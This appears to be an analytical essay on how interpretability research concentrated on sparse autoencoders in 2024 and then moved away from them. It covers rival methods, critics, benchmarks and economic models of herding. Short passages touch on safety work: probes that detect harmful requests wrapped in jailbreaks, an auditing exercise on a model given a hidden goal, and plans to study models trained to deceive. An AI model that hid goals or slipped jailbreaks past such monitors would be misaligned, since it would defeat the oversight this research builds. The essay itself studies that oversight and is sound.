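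Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) how this kind of search can go wrong. In a simple example, a model's activation is (x, 0, x) and its output is twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals x. Copying only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run where x is 5 into a run where x is 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as if that direction carried x, but the model normally uses the third number, which has not changed. This happens because the direction combines the first number, which tracks x but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but is normally zero.

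Makelov and Lange did this work at MATS with Nanda and Atticus Geiger, a leading researcher in causal abstraction who was then at Stanford. By mid-2024 Makelov was evaluating SAEs, so at least one person changed topic. But the approach was based mainly in universities and had never been large. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety counts only three papers on it in 2025. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits it with improving the steering of language models.

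### Circuit analysis and toy models

Circuit analysis lost its most visible group of researchers when Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to SAEs. The team's earlier study of how models recall facts had fallen short of its goal, so it may have switched because progress on circuits had stalled. Many people who took up SAEs also kept studying circuits, using SAE latents instead of neurons as the components.

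The loss of work on toy models is harder to see. Researchers had fully reverse-engineered very few networks, and Open Philanthropy worried in 2025 that the field might be overfitting to the network that does modular addition. It asked for work on a wider range, including networks that carry out logical operations or update beliefs. Simplex had already begun studying how networks update beliefs. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, one toss that comes up heads raises the chance that it is two-headed to 2/3. Small models trained on sequences with a hidden cause of this sort represent such probabilities linearly in their activations, but in early 2025 nobody had explained how the models compute them. A student with a few months and one graphics processor could have worked on that problem. Many such students trained SAEs in 2024, although nobody has counted them, so this is one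 of the likelier places for crowding out.

### Developmental interpretability

Timaeus and its collaborators use singular learning theory to study how structure forms during training. One of their main measures, λ, describes how much a network's parameters can vary without raising the loss much. Near a minimum, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a smaller λ means a flatter, simpler solution. For example, take a single parameter w and let ε be 0.0001. With a loss of w², λ is 1/2 and w can range over an interval 0.02 wide. With a loss of w⁴, λ is 1/4 and the interval is 0.2 wide. Researchers estimate λ throughout training and look for changes that mark when a new internal structure appears.

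The approach does not seem to have suffered from the SAE boom. It had its own organisation and mentors at MATS, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave it about twice as much money as it gave to projects that mentioned SAEs by name. Its mathematics probably kept more people away than SAEs did, and made even Lee Sharkey a little wary of supervising such projects.

### Nonlinear and geometric representations

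SAE researchers usually assume that each feature is a separate direction. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* disputes the strong version of this assumption, that any mechanism in a model can usefully be broken down into such directions. In a well-known counterexample, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A list of seven unrelated directions leaves out that order. Open Philanthropy judged the evidence for nonlinear representations to be weak in language models but strong in some other architectures.

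Interest in geometry grew alongside SAEs. Researchers used SAEs to find the weekday circle in 2024, and a paper on the geometry of concepts won a best paper award at that year's ICML workshop. That paper's result is in dispute, because Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues report getting similar results from random data in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. In May 2026 Goodfire listed four pieces of work on geometry within two weeks, including one on steering along curved surfaces and one on whether SAEs can capture geometry at all.

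### Models that are interpretable by design

Anthropic gave up trying to build models without superposition before it turned to dictionary learning, so SAEs can't have caused that decision. Open Philanthropy also set a high bar for such work, for reasons unrelated to SAEs.

A recent example of the approach is *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), which describes a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each layer's MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active can fire on any token. Labels written by a language model predicted whether a neuron was active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction. From results across 35 models, the team estimated that the number of active neurons can be cut from 64 to 8 without losing accuracy if the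 layer is made about 2.3 times as wide.

These models are tiny, but companies are now working on larger ones. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the company's interpretable models separate concepts more cleanly as they grow.

### The argument against studying activations alone

Parameter decomposition challenges SAEs most directly, because its supporters think that SAE researchers look for structure in the wrong place. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, set out the case while at Apollo Research. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in a layer's numbers, from features of the model, which its later computations use. Someone who studies one layer's activations in isolation, they argue, is likely to find patterns that the model never uses. They give four examples:

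- **Unused structure in the data.** A model receives two numbers and treats them as independent, but every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The curve will show up in the activations, and an SAE will spend latents on it, although the model knows nothing about it.
- **The wrong resolution.** An SAE cuts a curve into 500 short segments. The model itself uses 100 directions, which are coarse along most of the curve and fine where precision matters.
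- **Combined concepts.** A model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE learns one latent for each of the four combinations.
- **By-products of a computation.** A model uses ten neurons to approximate x². Only one combination of the ten matters, because it is the only one that the next weights read. Nothing in the activations singles it out.

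The third example follows from the SAE loss. If colour and shape are directions of length one at right angles, "blue square" is their sum and has length √2. A single latent for "blue square" therefore adds a penalty of about 1.41λ, where λ here is the sparsity weight, while separate latents for "blue" and "square" add 2λ. Training therefore favours the combined latent, whatever the later layers do.

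Readers objected that researchers can check whether a latent matters by changing it and watching the output. One author replied that this shows the latent has some effect, but can't distinguish the model's own feature from a direction that merely overlaps with it. Another reader argued that an SAE could still find the right concepts but divide them up differently from the model. The same author replied that this defence would apply equally to raw neurons, which describe the activations perfectly, and that the whole task is to work out the right units from the later computations. The reader answered that concepts are much harder to make out from raw neurons, and that it would be amazing just to know which concepts a model represents, even without knowing how it structures them.

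That answer is more convincing for monitoring a model than for reverse-engineering one. Monitoring requires a reliable signal, which a combined latent can provide, but tracing or editing a computation requires the parts that the model really uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq concede that they have no conclusive argument, but they think misleading features could harm even monitoring.

Two later results bear on the dispute. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the finding in its title, which one would expect if SAEs often pick up structure in the text. But when Bricken and colleagues tried SAEs on a random model in 2023, they found many latents for single tokens, which are easy to label automatically, so the scores may be partly at fault. Korznikov and colleagues' model allows a more direct test because its true units are known. They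 gave an SAE and a transcoder the right number of latents and the right sparsity. The transcoder's directions had an average similarity of 0.71 to the real ones (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.47 for the SAE's. Information about the computation helped, as Chughtai and Bushnaq would predict, although they doubt that ordinary transcoders solve the whole problem.

### Splitting the weights

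Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights rather than its activations, because the weights determine everything the model computes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first such method. The method searches for components that add up to the original parameters and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed on any input. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue across several layers, one component would ideally hold that fact, and removing it would not change the model's output on text about something else.

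Their method worked on toy models but was impractical for larger ones, because each component was as big as the whole network. It also worked only if researchers guessed roughly how many components were active at once. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, solved both problems. They split each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c·v_cᵀ

Each piece reads one direction, v_c, and writes to another, u_c. Given an activation x, it contributes (v_c·x)u_c. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, a piece takes 3,840 numbers to store, compared with about 2.4 million for a full copy of the matrix.

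A second network estimates each piece's importance on a given input as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay the same. The lower a piece's g, the more it can shrink, from not at all at g = 1 to vanishing entirely at g = 0. A penalty on g keeps the number of important pieces small.

The unimportant pieces should be removable in any combination, because their effects can cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. A test that only removed them together would wrongly dismiss both. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the test stricter by searching for the combinations that do the most damage. This also prevents the method from simply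 creating a separate component for every training example, like a lookup table.

In the x² example, a piece that writes to a direction that nothing later in the model uses has no effect on the output, so it counts as unimportant. The unused curve disappears for the same reason. The method still depends on the data, because a piece's importance varies with the inputs researchers choose. Researchers also still have to work out what a piece does by looking at the texts on which it matters, much as they do with latents.

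### What parameter decomposition had achieved by 2026

The methods of January and June 2025 had handled only toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the June method to small transformers in November. In May 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues published the first full decomposition of a language model. The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, which made it about the size of Pythia-70M, one of the models on which Cunningham's team had tried SAEs in 2023.

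They found about 10,000 working pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder latents. The method also worked on attention layers, which had long been difficult for SAEs and transcoders. Several attention heads shared the work of attending to the previous token, but two pieces were enough to capture this behaviour in part of the model. One reads the current position and the other reads earlier positions. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* also describes how the team traced the prediction of "her" in "the princess lost her crown". One path carried a signal of femaleness from "princess", and another responded to the verb "lost" and favoured pronouns such as "her".

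The comparison with transcoders was less decisive. Parameter decomposition lost less performance for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective. It had no clear lead when the team matched the objectives, though it performed better than transcoders when the test differed from the training.

The team also hand-edited a part of the model that recognises the eyes of an emoticon, so that the model completed every emoticon with a shocked "o" for a mouth. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and the researchers admit that they picked a favourable case.

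The method has more serious weaknesses. Some of the pieces it dismisses as unimportant can matter a great deal together. A 20-step search for harmful combinations of these pieces moved the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of difference, where 0 means no change, and a 320-step search moved them by 40. Runs from different random starting points also gave noticeably different pieces, with an average similarity of about 0.5 between the closest matches. Critics of SAEs had made much the same complaint.

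In a forum post also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team described the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Two months later, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) wrote in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that it would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to handle the largest language models. They proposed splitting only the parts of a model that handle chosen inputs. This let them extract the parts that process CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

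They also tried a 12-layer model that had learned to complete the Python code "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They found the pieces responsible and swapped the directions these write to. The model then imported numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np", and its other predictions hardly changed. This is good evidence that the pieces are real parts of the computation, because the training did not reward them for being swappable. However, short memorised phrases are easy to edit, and knowledge about the world will probably be harder.

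SAEs went from small models to Claude 3 Sonnet in about eight months, while parameter decomposition took 16 months to go from toy models to a model with 67 million parameters. Parameter decomposition might have advanced faster with more people and computing power, but it is also a harder optimisation problem, and the record doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

### What did the other approaches lose?

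The first parameter decomposition method did not yet exist in 2024, so nobody left that approach for SAEs. SAEs may have delayed the method, because Braun and Sharkey spent part of that year working on them, but SAE research also contributed to it. Braun and colleagues justified their method by listing the faults that SAE researchers had found, and they chose the active components with a technique that Bussmann and others had developed for SAEs. Bussmann later worked on the 2026 decomposition.

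His path supports a common reply to the charge of crowding out, that SAEs drew in people who would not otherwise have studied interpretability. The MATS survey allows a rough estimate of this effect. About a third of the winter scholars would otherwise have been taking classes or working outside alignment. If the same was true of the 22 scholars who wrote the SAE papers on MATS's lists, at most about 15 would have been doing other research, and only some of those would have chosen interpretability. Even a few people, though, could have made a large difference to an approach as small as causal abstraction.

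The reply is weaker for mentors, who were already in the field and could supervise only so many projects. Time that Nanda or Conmy spent on a new SAE design was not available for a toy model or a better probe. Experienced researchers' time was probably the scarcest resource that work on SAEs drew away from other methods.

Even so, the alternatives never disappeared. In August 2025 Potts wrote that he wanted the field to continue in the "creative, chaotic way that it has been", with theory alongside wild experiments. He was writing from a university, where SAEs had always been a smaller part of interpretability research.

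## Who objected to the concentration, and how were they answered?

On 5 August 2024, Christopher Potts wrote on Twitter that "the rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature" and that no record of successes justified pursuing only SAEs. In 2025 he praised the field's creative chaos. He repeats the 2024 remark in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his notes to a comic song about rival interpretability methods. Most other critics in 2024 objected to something else, such as the theory behind SAEs, Anthropic's publicity or the research community's habits. None of them seems to have called the field a monoculture.

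### Objections made during 2024

An early objection came in response to Sharkey's *Sparsify*, an April 2024 research agenda with SAEs among its core methods. One reader doubted that SAEs did what people claimed and offered to bet that mild tweaks to them would not yield human-readable explanations good enough to recover more than 75% of a model's training compute. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE recovered about 10% on an easier version of this test, which used the SAE's own numbers instead of human-readable explanations.

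The reader attacked the technique and people's confidence in it. They still thought ambitious interpretability was a decent bet, with perhaps a 5% chance of fully succeeding before AI greatly sped up the research, but they worried that many people in a very large field thought it was further along than it was. Sharkey answered that he wasn't convinced SAEs were the final solution either. He considered them the best tool available for the ambitious goal, and his agenda had asked for work on something better. Within a year, his group was working on splitting models' weights into parts instead.

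Stephen Casper, in *EIS XIII* (2024), criticised Anthropic in particular. Sixteen days before *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, he had listed ten things that the company's next SAE paper might achieve, with a probability for each. By his count it achieved three. He scored the paper by subtracting the sum of his probabilities from the number of achievements, which gave −0.74, so he had expected 3.74 achievements. The shortfall was small, yet the essay asked whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's research better than practical safety work did.

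Casper's stronger point was that Anthropic had shown striking examples but had not tested whether SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could. When a reader asked whether the steering demonstrations counted as a practical task, Casper replied that a better experiment would start from a list of changes chosen in advance, and that SAEs needed to compete with other ways of editing a model.

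Some readers defended Anthropic, saying that it was valuable to know whether SAEs worked on a large model and that independent researchers could not run that experiment. Casper had also blamed Anthropic's publicity for a false claim by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had told the British parliament that recent advances had resolved the problem of understanding AI. Readers answered that the firm was responsible for the claim, since Anthropic's researchers had said how much work remained. Casper accepted most of this, but thought that sweeping statements about interpretable features in large models had encouraged the mistake.

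He also wrote that SAE research was not misguided. One reader who shared his concerns came closer to Potts's complaint and leaned towards wanting less excitement about it, because it seemed bad to overrate a field that is supposed to detect subtle and dangerous failures.

In August, three days before Potts's tweet, Lewis Smith questioned the theory in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He worked on Google DeepMind's interpretability team but was giving his own views. He argued that finding more features that are directions does little to confirm that everything in a network works this way. He also distinguished the format of a representation from its meaning. A network might store understandable features in a more complicated form than directions, or store everything as directions that people cannot understand. In either case, an attempt to explain the network completely with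 SAE latents would fail. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that the post had anticipated the field's change of mind but probably had done little to cause it.

Some criticism came from people who were still working on SAEs. Chanin and colleagues published their study of feature absorption in September, and it led to better SAEs as well as more doubts about them.

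The following month, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) criticised the community's culture in *Mechanistic?*. Academics who studied language-processing networks had held their own workshop since 2018. When the mechanistic movement turned to language models in 2021, it shared its work mainly on forums and in chat groups, where many academics never saw it. Academics complained on social media that the newcomers kept reinventing their tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often becomes the movement's focus. Their example is the "flurry" of work that followed its 2023 SAE paper, for which they cite eleven follow-ups. They also cite seven earlier academic works on sparse coding. One, SPINE, had used sparse autoencoders to make word representations interpretable in 2017, when few people took an interest.

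The neglect had practical consequences, because academics had already found that, without careful experimental design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with stronger baselines and causal tests. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that SAEs share many of these problems, and the 2025 result on random transformers gave that warning some support.

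Saphra and Wiegreffe credited the movement with making interpretability popular and wanted the two communities to work together. They did not ask anyone to give up SAEs. Nanda had already conceded one of their points, that his colleagues submitted papers to general machine learning conferences but still neglected the specialised academic venues.

In 2024, MATS wanted less interpretability work of every kind. Open Philanthropy did not warn about too much focus on existing techniques until February 2025.

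### SAEs against simple methods

The comparisons that Casper had found missing arrived in early 2025. Potts's group built a benchmark, AxBench, in a few months on what he calls a shoestring budget. It tests whether a method can detect a given concept in a text, and whether it can steer a model to include the concept in a fluent, relevant answer. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that four simpler methods beat the SAE at detection, and that prompting and fine-tuning both beat it at steering. But a 2026 paper, which prompted Potts's song, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering.

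In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The ordinary probes read the whole activation, while the SAE probes read only the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two kinds of example. The team expected SAE probes to do worse when data were plentiful, since an SAE discards some information. It therefore concentrated on tests with few examples, unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data, where using only a few meaningful latents might keep a probe from learning accidental patterns in the training data.

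To imitate how a person would choose a tool, the researchers selected the best of five standard methods on one set of data and recorded its score on another. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. If SAE probes were a useful addition, the final score should have risen. With plentiful data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the final score fell slightly on average, so some of those selections must have been luck. Adding SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain with few examples or unequal classes. In direct comparisons with an ordinary probe, an SAE probe was no better when labels were wrong and often worse on unfamiliar data.

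One latent for the phrase "living room" identified it in English with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Evidently, not every latent works across languages as the ones Anthropic had emphasized did.

Some early successes disappeared when the baselines improved. The first SAE probes read only the last token and won on 2.2% of tasks. When they could draw on every token, they won on 19.6%. The team then built an ordinary probe that could also read every token, and the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that this happened repeatedly, and that it was discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to win. They did the work in Nanda's stream at MATS. They call their paper a single data point and say it is not a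 wholesale critique.

### Google DeepMind's study of harmful requests

Google DeepMind's announcement in March 2025 did the most to change opinion. The team of eight, including Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda, Conmy and Shah, reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is deceptive, they should already make something new possible. The team looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about and on which SAEs might do better than other methods.

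The team chose to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, even when the request came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model past its safety training. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another, and some of the harmful ones carried one of four jailbreaks. The team also included requests that only looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous sentence contains. Another 3,850 examples, drawn from different datasets, tested whether the probes worked on unfamiliar data. They used two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making a harmless request look harmful.

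An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, on the same scale as before. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on fresh examples of the same kind, but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar data. The team had expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents to carry over better to new jailbreaks than one without that restriction.

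The researchers wondered whether their SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they fine-tuned them on chat data. That closed only about half the gap. They also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, to see whether the SAE was losing relevant information. The probe's score fell by 0.0018 points on familiar test data and by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on unfamiliar data. The SAE was therefore discarding information that mattered mainly when the data was unfamiliar.

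SAEs did help in one way that the scores don't show. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. The team removed such clues before the final comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe.

Smith and colleagues were unsure why SAEs had done worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a good SAE would do poorly. Their SAEs may have missed or blurred the relevant concepts, which better training might fix. Or the latents may have represented misleading clues as clearly as real ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true.

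The team said it changed direction because similar results had accumulated, and that this one alone would not have persuaded it. The others included AxBench, the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge with SAEs. Successes against proper baselines were few and mostly came from narrow or artificial tasks. The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and turned to other problems, such as comparing models and studying ones trained to deceive.

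The team also speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". It thought the large investment had made most sense when SAEs might have transformed everything else in the field, which now looked unlikely. A single test of harmful requests could not settle this judgement about the share of effort SAEs should receive. The team still wanted people to work on SAEs, but to study why they fail instead of making small improvements to the balance between sparsity and accuracy.

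### Would a perfect SAE have passed?

A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that a probe on even an ideal SAE might lose to an ordinary probe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 independent concepts contribute equally to whether people call a request harmful, and that a perfect SAE has a latent for each. A probe limited to 20 of those latents has a correlation of √(20/100), or about 0.45, with the full sum, while an ordinary probe can use all 100 concepts. The reader also pointed out that Kantamneni's team had tested every task at the same layer, although the model might represent some concepts clearly only at another layer.

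According to the reply, the choice of layer did favour ordinary probes a little, but probably made little difference. The reply also included the concession that the results mattered little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovering features. But SAEs are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts and miss the ones that people need.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar objection to the DeepMind study. He thought it had tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That is a reasonable question, but the answer could be no even if SAEs did everything their supporters hoped. He suggested that a fairer test would let a person read the latents' labels and discard the irrelevant ones, as in SHIFT.

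Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to Marks's proposal, with a language model as the judge. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent improved the score on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the drop they were trying to explain. A careful person might do better than the language model, but the experiment supports the proposal only weakly.

One of the DeepMind authors replied to Marks that the decision was based on many results, and that the team disagreed about how much weight to give this one. A small gap would have been acceptable, but the large one still counted against SAEs because it suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

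Marks also argued that some of these defeats should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, because a problem solved by a method that involves no interpretation did not need interpretability. He included ordinary probes among such methods when people use them only as classifiers. Nanda counts them as interpretability because they check whether a concept is present. The two could therefore agree on the study's results and still disagree about whether they count against interpretability in general or only against sparse autoencoders.

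Marks conceded that the many people who had supported SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety" probably did have to change their minds. That plan depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. Marks himself had always treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of clustering activations, loosely connected to the model's workings, and he expected that if any interpretability was useful, rough interpretability would be.

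Another reader questioned the labels, because a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. An SAE that found the model's concept would do worse on the test but might predict the model's behaviour better. This reader suggested using that behaviour as the standard, by testing whether latents could predict when the model would refuse a request.

### The case for discovery

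Peng and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results. SAEs did badly on tasks where someone had named the concept in advance, as in "Does this text mention dogs?" They did better when the concept was the answer, as in "What makes people click on a headline?" An ordinary probe can't answer the second kind of question. The answer can be a familiar concept, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

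Their main examples are a study that used SAEs to generate hypotheses about headlines and speeches in Congress, and Anthropic's work on what a model represents when it does addition or writes a poem. Movva was also the lead author of the headline study, so the argument is partly a defence of his own research. But Nanda, who had no such stake, told 80,000 Hours that SAEs had beaten the established methods at generating such hypotheses and were faster and cheaper. He also praised an exercise, led by Marks, in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and a team with access to an SAE won the contest to find it.

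Researchers can also make discoveries without SAEs, however. Marks later noted that semantic search, which looks for texts with related meanings, was a good baseline in the hidden-goal exercise. Kantamneni and colleagues learned from an SAE latent that AI-written texts in one dataset were more likely to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. They then applied an ordinary probe for AI-written text to 2.8 million tokens of other text. It responded most strongly to punctuation, which pointed to the same clue. SAEs were still more convenient, because the tools for labelling latents already existed. They can also reveal several clues at once, while a probe tends to reveal only the strongest.

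Potts is more sceptical, because an SAE has a fixed number of latents and nobody has shown that it reliably finds the most important concepts. If an SAE has no latent for a concept, researchers cannot tell whether the model lacks the concept too. He also objects to the cost. By his estimate, training Gemma Scope took 6.3 × 10²² operations. One chip running 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 175,000 hours, which costs $210,000 to $350,000 at $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. This excludes storage and the cost of running Gemma itself.

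He argues that researchers could train an enormous number of small supervised models for that money. But someone would have to think of a concept before training each one, and Peng and colleagues want SAEs to overcome that limitation.

agarriga defends a more ambitious hope. The author had met people who took the bad results to mean that nobody should work on SAEs, and called this an overcorrection. The essay concedes that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variation in activations and that they had not helped in the author's own research. But researchers can add the unexplained remainder to a circuit as a separate component. If that component turns out to matter, they know that the SAE has missed something relevant. The essay also lists untried improvements, such as using earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active. All this supports further work on SAEs, but it doesn't show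 how large a share of the field they should have had.

### The attack on the whole field

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott used the DeepMind result in a much broader argument against mechanistic interpretability, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They treat SAEs as the latest in a series of disappointments that goes back to 2015. In their view, an AI model is a complex system like the weather, and people should study it through its large-scale patterns, just as they forecast rain without following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. They argue that compressing a model by a factor of at least a billion would lose the unusual cases in which it is most likely to be dangerous.

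They wanted funders and companies to scale down mechanistic interpretability, and they favoured representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity spread across many neurons. Hendrycks had helped to develop that approach, so he too was promoting his own research. Moving effort from SAEs to circuits or weight decomposition would have satisfied most critics of the concentration, but not them.

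The DeepMind study only partly fits their argument. The winning method read a pattern spread across many neurons, as they would recommend. But it found a concept that people understand, in a place where anyone could look for it, which is in tension with their suspicion that a model may not work with such concepts at all. The compression argument is also strongest against a complete explanation, because a probe for harmful requests or an account of one strange decision does not have to summarise the whole model.

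Nanda changed his view less than they did. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he said he used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". He no longer expected it to prove that a model was not deceptive, and did not think any other method could either. But he did not want people to conclude that they should massively reduce their investment in the field.

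He criticized the concentration more strongly. He said that SAEs had been "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024, and that they were useful but had received more attention than they deserved. He thought the field had focused on them too much even for someone who cared only about discovery, the task that suits them best. He admitted writing the March announcement "slightly provocatively" to speed up the change, and some people misread it as a claim that SAEs did not work. By the time of the interview, he thought the field had corrected itself a fair bit, though he still wanted it to diversify.

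The speed of that correction troubled Potts as much as the original enthusiasm had. He dates the fixation from about 23 May 2024, when Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, to 26 March 2025, when DeepMind made its announcement. During those months he met junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach to interpretability. In his account, researchers gave negative results little weight until influential insiders began to repeat them, and opinion then swung much further than the evidence justified.

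The dates are consistent with this, but the insiders had also listened to outsiders. Smith and colleagues name AxBench, from Potts's group, among the results that changed their minds. The evidence had also improved. In 2024 Casper and Potts could only point out that nobody had made the important comparisons, but by March 2025 several teams had made them.

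## Was it herding or a reasonable bet?

Potts believes that researchers followed influential insiders into SAEs and later followed them out. Economists call this herding and have studied it mostly among investors. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, write that an investor herds if learning what others have done reverses her decision. By that definition, a researcher herded into SAEs if she picked them only because she knew that so many others were picking them.

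The rival explanation is that many people saw the same good evidence and independently reached the same conclusion. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding". For example, many investors may sell shares when interest rates rise, although none is copying the others. Bikhchandani and Sharma consider this efficient, whereas deliberate imitation may not be, but they warn that it may be impossible to tell the two apart from people's behaviour. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015), earlier studies treated similar trading by investors as herding, although a public announcement could have produced the same pattern. For the same reason, even a large share of papers about SAEs can't show whether researchers copied each other.

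People may also do what others do for the practical benefits, such as the free tools that come with a popular method. Someone who chooses a method for that reason is responding to its popularity, but doesn't have to believe it is the best one.

### How sensible people can all be wrong

Two papers in 1992 showed that copying can make sense for each person and still lead everyone to the wrong choice. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) includes among its opening examples academics who work on a topic because it is "hot". Its main example is two restaurants, A and B, where everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Of 100 diners, 99 also have a private tip in favour of B, but the one whose tip favours A arrives first and goes in. The second diner infers the first one's tip, which cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% and chooses A too. She would have chosen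 A whatever her tip was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 end up at A.

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch call this an informational cascade. It begins when the choices a person has seen others make outweigh her own evidence, so she would do the same thing whatever her evidence was.

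To see how often a cascade goes wrong, suppose researchers choose one after another between SAEs and a rival method, each equally likely to be better. Each researcher forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. She can see the earlier choices but not the impressions behind them, and she follows her own impression if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Suppose researchers decide in turn whether to work on SAEs, and each knows her own impression of them and what earlier researchers chose. The first follows her impression. The second also follows her own, even if it conflicts with the first's, because the evidence is then evenly balanced. The third can therefore infer both impressions from their choices. If both chose SAEs, she does too, even if her own impression is unfavourable, because it is outnumbered two to one. Everyone after her does the same. If the first two disagreed,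 their impressions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

The first two are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A cascade therefore starts with probability 0.58 and has about a 16% chance (0.09/0.58) of being wrong. If the first two disagree, the next two face the same odds, so after ten people there is about a 1% chance that no cascade has started. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch instead have undecided people toss a coin, which makes the second choice less informative and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%.

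A cascade's 16% error rate is better than the 30% of a researcher working alone. But if 40 researchers pooled their impressions and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 1% of the time. In a cascade, nearly all of that information goes unused. An observer who understands the process should be about 84% confident in the crowd's choice after two people have made it, and no more confident after a hundred have. So a cascade is also fragile, and one public finding against SAEs, as reliable as a single private impression, would be enough for the next doubter to follow her own judgement again.

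The outsider who guessed in early 2025 that half of mechanistic interpretability was SAEs gave a good example of cascade reasoning. In response to the new results on random transformers, the commenter thought it unlikely that so many talented people were mistaken. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of them decided independently. If the five researchers in the example above had chosen SAEs without seeing one another's choices, the chance that SAEs were the better method would be 98.6%. If the last three had followed the first two, it would be 84%.

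The commenter was asking for other views, and deferring to specialists is often sensible for an outsider. Several replies offered evidence rather than appealing to how many researchers agreed. One pointed to Anthropic's test on a random model, and another suggested comparing SAEs with a linear probe. One researcher conceded that the field might have gone wrong, but not for the reasons in the new paper. The commenter's remark illustrates how cascades work, but it isn't evidence of how the researchers chose their topics.

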